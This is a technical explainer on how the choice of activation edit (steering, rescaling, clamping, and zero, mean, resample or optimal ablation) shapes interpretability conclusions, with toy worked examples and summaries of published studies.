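# How the form of an activation intervention shapes conclusions about model internals

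## The ways of editing an activation and the claims they support

An activation intervention is an experiment in which a researcher changes some of the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares the output with the output without the change. It is the usual way to test whether part of a network has a proposed function in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work by analyzing their internal computations.

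An edit can multiply an activation's values, add something to them, or replace them with zero, an average, or the values the network computed on another input. Two of these methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part of the same network, as a toy example with small whole numbers shows below.

### What there is to edit

Most current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The components of a layer are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer and one token position for one input. After training, the network's weights stay fixed while its activations change with each input, so editing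 an activation affects only that run of the model.

Most of the edits in this literature act on the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own: at any depth it is just the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. If $x^l$ is the stream on its way into layer $l$, then

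$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, and that result stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An edit to the stream can therefore affect every later layer, so an experimenter can't tell from a changed output alone which of those layers contributed to the change.

The stream has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, and a single entry need not mean anything. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors $v$ that they take to stand for concepts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a common way to find one, which is to average the activations over prompts that elicit a behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that elicit the opposite. Scaling the difference to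 length one gives $v$. The projection $z = x \cdot v$ is a single number that measures how far the activation $x$ extends along $v$. Since $x$ is $zv$ plus a remainder at right angles to $v$, one can change $z$ without changing the remainder.

The other main source of candidate concepts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large stock:

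$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Here the encoder vector $e_i$ reads the value $f_i$ of feature $i$, the decoder vector $d_i$ writes it, and $b$ and $b_i$ are learned constants. Training penalises both reconstruction error and large feature values, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such networks on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the biggest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so an experimenter who edits one feature has to decide what to do with the unexplained part. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), every edit keeps that part, so the activation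 changes only by $d_i$ times the change in $f_i$.

From here on, "feature" covers both a direction and an SAE unit, and $z$ stands for the value of either.

### Why observing is not enough

A feature can track a concept perfectly without influencing what the model does. Arora makes this point in *The Hittite problem* about probes, which are small models trained to predict a concept from an activation. Suppose a language model internally gives every word in its vocabulary its own entry. A flexible enough probe will learn to tell nouns from other words by memorising which entries are nouns, whether or not the model uses that category. The probe's success shows only that the information is available.

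Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe a real example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal lab notes. Their prompt asks for the colour of grass in one word. Two features, from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, fire on the same token in similar middle layers. By the usual descriptions both are about green, because similar text activates them most strongly and they promote similar output words. Inhibiting the first feature changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second changes nothing. But the second feature is connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and when the prompt asks for the hex value of green, inhibiting it changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The lack of effect in the first test was therefore a result about that feature on that prompt, and did not show that the feature has no effect in general.

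There is a similar step from watching to editing in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One SAE feature fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on errors like division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. The paper is explicit that all this shows only a response to bugs. To look for an influence, the team fixed the feature at three times its maximum while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message that nothing in the code warranted. With the feature at minus five times its maximum, on code that did contain a bug, the model predicted the output of the working version. This is good evidence that the feature can influence the output. It is less clear what it implies about ordinary runs, since no ordinary input gives the feature either of those values. (The encoder cannot output a negative number at all.)

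### The forms of edit

The form of an edit is the rule that determines the new value $z'$. The edit's strength is the size of the change, which the experimenter can set freely for some forms.

Additive steering adds the same amount to the activation on every input, $z' = z + a$. Rescaling multiplies the activation by a factor, $z' = cz$, where $c$ above 1 amplifies it and $c$ between 0 and 1 weakens it. Clamping replaces the activation with a constant, $z' = k$.

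The ablations also discard the old value, but each uses a particular kind of replacement. Zero ablation writes $z' = 0$. Mean ablation writes $z' = m$, the average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation writes $z' = z_{\text{other}}$, the value the model computed on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that people also call copying activations between inputs activation patching, interchange intervention, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis.

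Projection-out removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction $v$: $x' = x - (x \cdot v)v$. This sets the projection $z = x \cdot v$ to zero. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) add a multiple of a "refusal direction" to make a model refuse requests, $x' = x + \alpha v$, and project the same direction out to stop it refusing. Zero ablation also sets $z$ to zero, but people mostly apply it to a component's whole output, which removes every direction at once, whereas projection-out leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

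In the example, input A contains the concept and has $z = 4$, while input B lacks it and has $z = 0$. The mean is 2, and on ordinary unedited inputs $z$ runs from 0 to 4, which is its natural range. A later layer computes $\max(0, z - 1)$, so its output stays at 0 until $z$ exceeds 1 and then rises one for one with $z$. Without any edit, the layer outputs 3 on A and 0 on B.

| Edit | New value | z on A | Change in reading on A | z on B | Change in reading on B |
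|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | $z + 4$ | 8 | +4 | 4 | +3 |
| Double | $2z$ | 8 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp to 4 | $4$ | 4 | 0 | 4 | +3 |
| Zero ablation | $0$ | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | $2$ | 2 | −2 | 2 | +1 |
| Resample from the other input | $z_{\text{other}}$ | 0 | −3 | 4 | +3 |
| Projection-out | $z - z = 0$ | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the activation has no effect on B, where it is zero. An experimenter who amplified the feature on inputs like B would therefore report that it has no influence, while one who added 4 on the same inputs would report a large influence. Adding 4 changes the reading on both inputs, but by different amounts, because on B the first unit only reaches the threshold. Adding just 1 would leave the reading on B unchanged. Clamping to 4 changes only B, because A is already at 4. Mean ablation increases the activation on B, even though its name suggests removal.

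We can write every edit as an addition, $z' = z + \delta$. For steering, $\delta$ is the constant $a$. For rescaling it is $(c-1)z$, for clamping $k - z$, for mean ablation $m - z$, for resampling $z_{\text{other}} - z$, and for zero ablation and projection-out $-z$. On any one input, the forms differ only in how much they add, and several may add the same amount. Doubling A is the same edit as adding 4 to it when A is 4, and clamping B to 4 is the same as adding 4 to it when B is 0. Telling the forms apart requires inputs with different values of $z$, because the forms differ in how $\delta$ varies with $z$.

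For A, adding 4 and doubling both raise $z$ to 8, twice the highest value any input produces. These are the only edits in the table that leave the natural range. Adding 4 for B gives 4, which is within the range, so whether an edit stays in range depends on the input as well as the edit's form and strength. A value within the range can still be abnormal. If every input resembles either A or B, the later layer never receives the mean value of 2 in normal operation. Arora raises this worry about mean ablation, and a related one about zero ablation, since a network may well represent the absence of a feature with a nonzero value.

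### Four claims an edit may support

Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that the same operations are used both to diagnose what causes a behaviour and to change it. An engineer who wants a politer model may need to know only that an edit works, but explaining how the model works requires more than that. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, an audit of several published features, Che and Li (2026) separate four claims, which they call association, control, sufficiency and use.

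Association means that the feature tracks the concept. In the example, the feature is 4 on A and 0 on B, which shows association without any edit. Control means that editing the feature changes the behaviour, even if only at values that ordinary inputs never produce. Sufficiency means that the values the feature takes on ordinary inputs are enough to produce the behaviour. The test is installation, which copies A's value into B. Here it raises the reading on B from 0 to 3, the full difference between the unedited readings on A and B. Use means that the model's own computation depends on the feature. One test is removal, which copies B's value into A and here lowers the reading on A from 3 to 0.

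All four claims hold in the example, but with a different later layer, some can hold while others fail. Suppose the layer reads $\max(0, z - 6)$ and no natural input takes $z$ above 6. The reading is then 0 on both A and B, and neither installation nor removal changes anything. Adding 4 to A still takes $z$ to 8 and the reading to 2. The experimenter has found a way to control the model through a mechanism it never uses on natural inputs.

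Or suppose a second feature $w$ has the same values as $z$, and the output is the larger of the two readings. Installing $z = 4$ in B gives the full 3, but removing $z$ from A does nothing because $w$ still supplies 3. If the output is instead the smaller of the two readings, installing $z$ alone does nothing, while removing it eliminates the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first arrangement an OR gate and the second an AND gate. They stress that copying from the input with the behaviour tests what suffices to restore it, that copying the other way tests what is necessary to maintain it, and that neither result implies the other. If removing a feature has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores it, because another feature may supply the same information.

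*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's assistant persona, considers ablating a feature, patching in a value from another context, and steering. It chooses steering in both directions, partly because ablation, it argues, often produces false negatives. A concept may be split across several SAE features, and the model can pick up the same information again from another token. This concern is reasonable, but switching to steering changes the claim being tested as well as the test's sensitivity. A positive result now supports the claim that the feature can control the model's output. The paper acknowledges that steering moves the model away from its ordinary activations, and that basing the size of its edits on each feature's peak value is a convention that makes the generated text easy to judge.

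Roughly, adding, rescaling and clamping at a strength the experimenter chooses give evidence of control. Evidence of sufficiency requires writing in values that ordinary inputs produce. Resampling always does this, and clamping does if the experimenter chooses $k$ carefully. Removing a value gives evidence about use, provided the replacement is the value the model would have had without the concept. In the example that value is zero because B has a value of zero, but it can be nonzero in other cases, which is a real problem for projection-out.

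### Site, tokens and output measure

Besides the form of an edit, one has to specify its site, the tokens it applies to, and the output measure. The site might be the residual stream after some layer, the output of one attention head, or a single SAE feature. The tokens might be just the last one in the prompt or all of them. Che and Li argue that a claim about a feature should state all three, together with the representation and the rule for writing the new value.

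The conclusion can depend as much on the measure as on the edit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that adds 2 to a word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The word's probability may rise by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its initial value. Measures that only count right and wrong answers are even cruder. In the worked example, an experimenter who records only whether the reading exceeds 2 will see mean ablation's effect on A (from 3 to 1) but miss its effect on B (from 0 to 1).

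The comparisons from here on mainly vary the form of the edit, but published comparisons sometimes also vary the token positions where it is applied. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* ablates a feature at every token position except the first, but steers only at the last position of the prompt. If the two edits gave conflicting results for a feature, the cause could be either the form of the edit or the token positions.

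## What each edit measures when it is small

Researchers usually report an edit's effect as an average over many inputs. For small edits, simple algebra gives that average for each form of edit, and different forms average different quantities even when they act on the same feature.

Let $F$ be the output measure, such as a logit or a log-probability. Let $g$ be its sensitivity to the feature, which is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $z$ when nothing else about the input changes. This sensitivity differs from input to input. A small edit that changes $z$ by $\delta$ changes $F$ by roughly $\delta g$, so its average effect is roughly $E[\delta g]$, where $E$ is the average over inputs. Substituting each form's $\delta$ gives that form's approximate average effect.

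This estimate, called attribution patching, is popular because it takes little compute. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives $g$ for every component at once. *AtP* (2024) counts two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, whereas real patching needs a separate run for every component.

### The average effect of each form

Adding $a$ has an average effect of $a\,E[g]$, because $a$ is the same on every input. Rescaling by $c$ gives $(c-1)\,E[zg]$. Zero ablation gives $-E[zg]$, and so does projection-out, with $z$ as the projection. Clamping to $k$ gives $E[(k-z)g]$. For mean ablation $\delta$ is $m - z$ with $m = E[z]$, so

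$$E[(m-z)g] = E[z]E[g] - E[zg] = -\mathrm{Cov}(z,g).$$

The covariance is positive if the output tends to be more sensitive to the feature on inputs where the feature is high. Resample ablation gives the same $-\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)$ when the replacement comes from an independently drawn input, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines it. This result doesn't hold for matched pairs, such as those used for installation and removal, because the replacement value then depends on which input the experimenter is editing.

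We reuse inputs A and B, with $z = 4$ and $z = 0$, and assume they are equally common. We replace the later layer of the earlier example with one of two smoother layers. In the first, $F = z$, so $g$ is 1 on both inputs. In the second, $F = z^2/8$, so $g = z/4$, which is 1 on A and 0 on B.

| Edit | First-order average | $F = z$ (exact) | $F = z^2/8$, estimate | $F = z^2/8$, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
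| Add 1 | $a\,E[g]$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Double | $(c-1)\,E[zg]$ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Zero ablation or projection-out | $-E[zg]$ | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Mean ablation | $-\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)$ | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Independent resampling | $-\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Clamp to 4 | $E[(k-z)g]$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Addition gives every input the same weight, whereas rescaling weights inputs by how active the feature is. The difference matters a lot for features that rarely fire. Suppose a feature is 4 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, and that $g$ is 5 on the one input and −1 on the other ninety-nine. Adding 1 lowers the output by 0.94 on average, while doubling raises it by 0.2. The result for addition comes almost entirely from inputs where the feature was absent.

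The quantity $E[zg]$ in the rescaling formula has also long been used to decide which parts of a network to delete. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) multiplies each attention head's output by a mask variable and ranks heads by how sensitive the model is to that variable. By the chain rule, this sensitivity is $zg$ (for a whole head, the dot product of its output and the gradient).

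Clamping connects addition to the ablations, since its formula splits into two parts:

$$E[(k-z)g] = (k-m)\,E[g] - \mathrm{Cov}(z,g).$$

To first order, setting a feature to a constant $k$ therefore has the same average effect as steering by $k - m$, plus the covariance term. The steering part is zero for mean ablation and $-m\,E[g]$ for zero ablation, which accounts for the whole first-order difference between the two.

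A component with a large constant offset will look important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats Nanda's example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Zero-ablating this head could wreck the model even though the head carries no information about the input. Mean-ablating the first-layer heads of the paper's own small model raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper concluded that the heads' outputs hardly depend on their inputs. That could explain the small increase, but the outputs might instead vary a lot in ways that later layers ignore.

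*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zero ablation partly because the mean ablations tested barely distinguished between groups of heads. To first order, any extra separation from zeroing comes from the heads' average outputs. This separation is relevant to the paper's stated question of what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely, but it is weaker evidence that the heads respond to anything in the prompt.

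### Curvature

With $F = z^2/8$, doubling gives +3 and zeroing gives −1, although the formulas predict equal and opposite effects. The difference comes from curvature, $H$, the rate at which $g$ changes with $z$. The next term in the expansion of any edit is $\tfrac12 E[\delta^2 H]$. Since $\delta$ is $z$ for doubling and $-z$ for zeroing, $\delta^2$ is the same for both, and the two effects sum to $E[z^2 H]$. Here $E[z^2] = 8$ and $H = 1/4$, so the sum is 2, which matches $3 - 1$. The cubic terms cancel in this sum, so it is a fairly clean measure of curvature (measured imbalances in real models are covered under rescaling, below).

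Curvature also separates mean ablation from resampling. Both move $z$ to $m$ on average, but resampled values scatter around $m$, and the scatter adds

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(z)\,E[H].$$

In the example this is $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times \tfrac14 = 0.5$, exactly the gap between −0.5 and 0 in the table.

If the output depends on $z$ alone, independent resampling only shuffles the same outputs among the inputs, so the average change in output is zero even though the feature fully determines the output. The average change is also zero if the feature's contribution simply adds to the other contributions. A nonzero average under independent resampling therefore requires the feature to interact with something else in the input.

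### Why signed averages and losses disagree

In the $F = z$ column, mean ablation lowers A by 2 and raises B by 2, so its average effect is zero. Averaging the absolute changes gives 2 instead.

A measure based on the loss also detects the damage. Suppose the model has to answer yes or no, its log-odds for "yes" are $z - 2$, and the right answer is yes on A and no on B. Mean ablation sets $z$ to 2, which lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.88 to 0.5 on both inputs. The log-odds change by −2 on A and +2 on B, so their average change is still zero, but the loss (minus the log-probability of the right answer) rises from 0.13 to 0.69 on both.

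The 0.57 increase has two causes. The loss compares each input with its own correct answer, so its sensitivity to $z$ is negative on A and positive on B, and the covariance is no longer zero. The nonzero covariance accounts for 0.24 of the increase, and curvature accounts for the rest. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) splits the curvature of this loss under steering into two parts. One comes from how the loss depends on the logits and is never negative, so it cannot cancel between inputs. The other comes from the layers between the edit and the logits and can have either sign.

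Researchers who prune networks encountered this problem early. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) observes that the signed product of an activation $z$ and the loss gradient $g$ tends to zero on average, while its absolute value does not. The zero average is expected because training could have rescaled the component's output by changing the weights, so at a minimum of the loss no small rescaling lowers it, and $E[zg]$ is zero. The paper uses the absolute value instead. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) describes other methods that keep only the second-order term, which is $z^2H/2$ for zeroing.

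Taking the absolute value, though, makes an attention head that does harm count as important in the same way as one that helps. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses the absolute value in its head score to prevent cancellation across samples, and it acknowledges that masking a head can lower the loss on some of them.

Effects can also cancel within a single input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the first-order effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts' combined effect has the opposite sign. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the activation changes by (1, 0) and the output's gradient is (1, 1), so patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between those two vectors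 has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. A large effect from one direction is therefore poor evidence that the direction isolates the concept.

### Edit size and sensitivity in four language models

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* applies similar algebra to SAE features. It writes the average first-order effect as the average edit times the average sensitivity, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is zero for fixed-size steering. For both zero and mean ablation, it is the $-\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)$ derived above, summed over token positions.

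The experiments used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE at one layer of each, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. The output measure was the log-probability of the correct answer. The researchers chose features on 7,063 prompts, using an importance score computed from activations and outputs, and measured effects on 1,755 others. They made estimates only within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, because differences between answers would otherwise have dominated the estimates.

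Under zero ablation, the covariance between a feature's value and the model's sensitivity to it was larger than the product of their averages for 52% of feature–task pairs on GPT-2, 34% and 39% on the Gemma models, and 17% on Llama, which had only 23 pairs. Predicting an ablation's effect from the averages alone will therefore quite often give the wrong sign. Including the covariance reversed the predicted direction in 26% of pairs on GPT-2, 17% and 18% on the Gemma models, and 4% on Llama.

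Rare firing explains much of this. At a single position, the ratio of the covariance to the product of the averages equals the correlation between $z$ and $g$, multiplied by each one's standard deviation divided by its mean. A feature that takes one fixed value on 1% of prompts and is zero on the rest has a standard deviation about ten times its mean, so even a correlation of 0.1 can matter. The shares above also depend on which features one picks. Among features that were chosen by a different score and fired at the last token of at least 10% of prompts, the covariance was the larger term in only 3–4% of cases on the Gemma models.

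When the researchers zeroed single features and predicted each prompt's change from its own edit and gradient, they got the sign right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. The comparison somewhat favors the gradient, because the probe used only the last token while the ablation also covered earlier ones, and a prediction of no change counted as an error. The size of the change was harder to predict than its sign. Predicted and actual changes correlated above 0.9 on GPT-2 and Llama but below 0.6 on both Gemma models.

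The size of an edit can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. The paper illustrates this with one prompt, picked after the fact. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature with the highest importance score changes the activation by a vector of length 97 but raises the probability only to 0.353. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd changes the activation by a vector a quarter as long and raises the probability to 0.403.

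For steering, the gradient estimate agreed almost perfectly with the measured effect at steps of a quarter of a standard deviation. This checks the gradients more than it shows they can predict useful steering, because the median change in the answer's probability at this step size was less than 0.1%. The agreement was also closer because the effect was measured as half the difference between steering up and steering down, which cancels the curvature. The estimate was off by more than half for 4–24% of the pairs chosen by importance score when steps were as large as the feature's highest observed value, and for 65–74% at five times that value.

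### Where the approximation fails

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching's estimates with the results of real patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

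The curvature that causes the estimate's error comes mostly from the layers after the edit. Zhang and Wang found that it was 2 to 66 times what the component's own nonlinearity would suggest and that the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting the component doesn't show whether the estimate is reliable. Correcting the estimate with the second-order term for the whole network helps in most cases. On a number-comparison task with Gemma-2-2B, it cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. But on a task with Pythia-410M that involves identifying which of two people receives an object, the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the edit into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

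Zero curvature at the starting point does not guarantee a good estimate either. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives the example $F(z) = z + Kz^3$. At $z = 0$ the slope is 1 and the curvature is 0, so the linear estimate for a step of −1 is a change of −1. The actual change is $-1 - K$, and $K$ can be arbitrarily large. To guarantee a good estimate, the curvature must be bounded along the entire path of the edit.

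Tanyel and Ayvaz partly remedy this by taking the gradient halfway between the old and new activations. This removes the second-order error when patching a whole activation. In the $z^2/8$ example, zeroing A moves $z$ from 4 to 0. The sensitivity at $z = 2$ is 0.5, which gives $-4 \times 0.5 = -2$, the exact change on A. The sensitivity at the start gives −4.

How well first-order estimates predict the real effects of an edit varies a lot between settings. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrank the residual stream at single tokens of worked solutions to maths problems in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the median drop in the answer's log-likelihood stayed within about 10% of the first-order prediction. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that its estimates explained only 27% of the variance in real patching effects and were about twice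 as large as those effects. For $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and real effects.

The errors don't necessarily average out over more prompts, either. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the total error to four components and found that the errors were consistently biased. A few real patches on the worst components will therefore fix most of the problem. But a gradient at the starting point can't reveal a threshold further along. In the earlier example with $\max(0, z-1)$, the sensitivity on B is exactly zero, yet adding 4 raises the reading by 3.

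## Replacing a component's output with zero, a mean or another value

Running the edited model avoids the errors that come from estimating its effects with gradients, but the experimenter still has to choose what value replaces a component's output. Later layers read the sum of earlier outputs, so leaving a component out is the same as setting its output to zero, and those layers process zero like any other value.

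### What each replacement removes and adds

Many comparisons of ablations use one small task, indirect object identification, on one old model, GPT-2 small from 2019. In this task, a prompt such as "After Ann and Bob arrived, Ann handed the keys to" should continue with "Bob". An attention head's output might carry both the repeated name and a signal that the next word is a name. The repeated name varies between prompts, while the signal is the same on all of them.

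Zero ablation removes both the particular name and the signal. Mean ablation, using an average over prompts from this task, removes the name but keeps the signal. Resample ablation also keeps the signal, but it inserts the repeated name from another prompt, along with anything else the head picked up from that prompt's wording. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs.

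Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement value from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names, so that only the information about the names is wrong. Gaussian-noise ablation adds random numbers to the original value, usually at the embeddings of the important words (the vectors that start the residual stream). Optimal ablation replaces the value with a constant trained to change the model's output as little as possible.

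| Ablation | Value inserted | What later layers still receive | False information that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing from the component | Whatever zero happens to signal to later layers |
| Mean | Average over chosen inputs | Whatever is the same on all of them | A blend that may match no input |
| Resample | Value on an independently drawn input | Whatever is the same on all inputs | Details of the other input |
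| Counterfactual | Value on a matched prompt | Whatever the two prompts share | The detail that differs |
| Gaussian noise | Original value plus random numbers | A blurred version of the original | Random disturbance |
| Optimal | Trained constant | Whatever one constant can supply | As little as training can achieve |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls an ablation total if the inserted value is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual and noise ablation are partial, because the inserted value still depends on the input and can preserve some information about it.

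Replacing activations with those from a matched prompt changes the least, but many behaviours don't allow matched prompts. Inserting "not" into a sentence about Paris moves every later word by one position, so copying activations position by position puts the wrong word's activation at almost every position. Resampling has the same problem when prompts differ in structure. On GPT-2 small, resampling does more damage in the name task, whose prompts follow several templates, than in a task about completing ranges of years, whose prompts all follow one template.

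### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm the output. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing gives those layers wrong information. The inserted value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with what other components supply and produce a combination that never occurred in training. Measuring how much a model relies on a component requires the harm from deletion alone, but the measured damage includes both.

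In the yes-or-no example from the previous section, the log-odds for "yes" are $z - 2$, so the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 on A, where $z = 4$, and 0.12 on B, where $z = 0$. We measure damage by the KL divergence of the edited prediction from the original one, which is zero when the two agree.

Mean ablation sets $z$ to 2, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on both inputs and raises the loss by 0.33. Without $z$, the model cannot tell the inputs apart and an even split is the best prediction, so 0.33 is the increase due to deleting $z$. Zero ablation does nothing to B but makes the model answer on A as if the input were B, which raises the loss by 1.52 on A and 0.76 on average. Independent resampling also raises it by 0.76 on average, because it inserts the wrong input's value half the time. A counterfactual ablation that always inserts the other input's value raises the loss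 by 1.52 on both inputs.

Any loss above 0.33 is due to spoofing. Ordinary inputs produce both 0 and 4, so keeping an edit within the natural range does not prevent spoofing. The contrast grows with the model's confidence. If the model were certain of its answer on each input, an even split would give a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, and a confident wrong answer would give an infinite loss.

### The constant that does the least damage

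Optimal ablation tries to isolate deletion by searching for the least harmful constant. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and $M(x, a)$ its output when the component's value is $a$. The average damage from inserting $a$, and the optimal constant, are

$$\ell(a) = E_X\big[L(M(X,a),\, M(X))\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \ell(a),$$

where $L$ is the KL divergence. The unedited model has no divergence from itself, so $\ell(a)$ is also the loss gap, the amount by which the edit raises the loss.

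No total ablation can have a smaller gap than $a^*$. Suppose an ablation inserts a value $A$, which may be random, as in resampling. Since $A$ is independent of the input, fixing $A = a$ leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, and the average damage is $\ell(a)$. The ablation's overall gap is therefore the average of $\ell(A)$, which is at least $\ell(a^*)$ because $\ell(A)$ is never smaller than that. The proof requires $A$ to be independent of the input, so the result doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or noise.

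In the yes-or-no example, $a^*$ is 2, which equals the mean. The mean is also optimal for squared error when the output is linear in the component's value and the slope is independent of that value. In other cases the mean can be a poor choice, and no formula gives a better one, so the researchers start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

A 2024 test covered all 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the name task. For counterfactual ablation, the names in each prompt were replaced with random ones.

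| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Average gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 0.0296 | 1 |

For a typical component, a better constant removes at least two thirds of the damage caused by zero, mean or resample ablation. Optimal ablation also comes closest to the counterfactual ranking of components. The researchers take this as support for the method because matched prompts avoid most conflicts with the rest of the input. The bigger difference in agreement with that ranking is between zero ablation and the other methods. Mean and resample ablation agree with it about equally well, although their gaps differ in size.

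The counterfactual and optimal gaps are nearly equal for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. Some components must therefore look far more important under counterfactual ablation than under optimal ablation, and for those components the two methods can't both be measuring only the effect of deletion.

### Whether the excess is all spoofing

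When another total ablation produces a larger gap than optimal ablation, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* attributes the entire excess to spoofing. It reasons that lost information can't explain the difference, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the input and yet does less damage. This would hold if a constant could help only by being neutral, but a trained constant can also help by changing how the model uses its other components.

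Suppose the yes-or-no model has a second feature $w$, which also equals 4 on A and 0 on B, and a gate that opens when $z$ exceeds 6. The log-odds are $z - 2$ as before while the gate is closed, and $w - 2$ when it is open. Ordinary inputs never open the gate, so the unedited model gets its whole answer from $z$. Mean ablation still gives a gap of 0.33 and an even split, without inserting any false information. Setting $z$ to the constant 8 opens the gate and restores every output exactly, so the optimal gap is zero. Under the inference, all of the 0.33 would count as spoofing and $z$ would count as unimportant, even though the unedited model depends on it entirely.

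The paper acknowledges that trained constants may activate unused mechanisms, but considers this unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste a model's capacity. That is a fair argument against exact duplicates like $w$. But a constant only needs to activate a mechanism that helps somewhat, and transformers do have redundancy, as when later layers compensate for an ablated component. One could check for this problem by comparing the trained constant with the component's ordinary values. In the example, the constant is 8, twice the largest ordinary value.

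A subtler difficulty is that training fits the constant to the task. If a head signals "a name comes next" on every prompt, the constant can preserve that signal, while zero ablation removes it. The signal is true, and it would be informative among English sentences in general, but it carries no information among the task's prompts because it never varies. The paper defines deletion as the loss of information specific to the input. Under that definition, the harm from losing this signal must count as spoofing, even though it comes from a true signal being absent.

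García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, show that a model can still perform a task when constants replace the outputs of most of its attention heads. They pruned GPT-2 small for the task of predicting the third letter of an acronym. Starting from the last layer, their procedure discarded each component whose ablation changed the model's predictions by less than a threshold. With mean ablation, it could discard all but two attention heads while keeping every MLP layer, and the model still got every validation prompt right. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once the model had shrunk by more than about 20%.

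The two heads perform this task with the outputs of the other 142 heads replaced by their averages over acronym prompts, so it would be misleading to credit the two heads alone with everything attention contributes. The researchers attribute the failure of zero ablation to later components receiving abnormal input. Losing the signals that all acronym prompts share would have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

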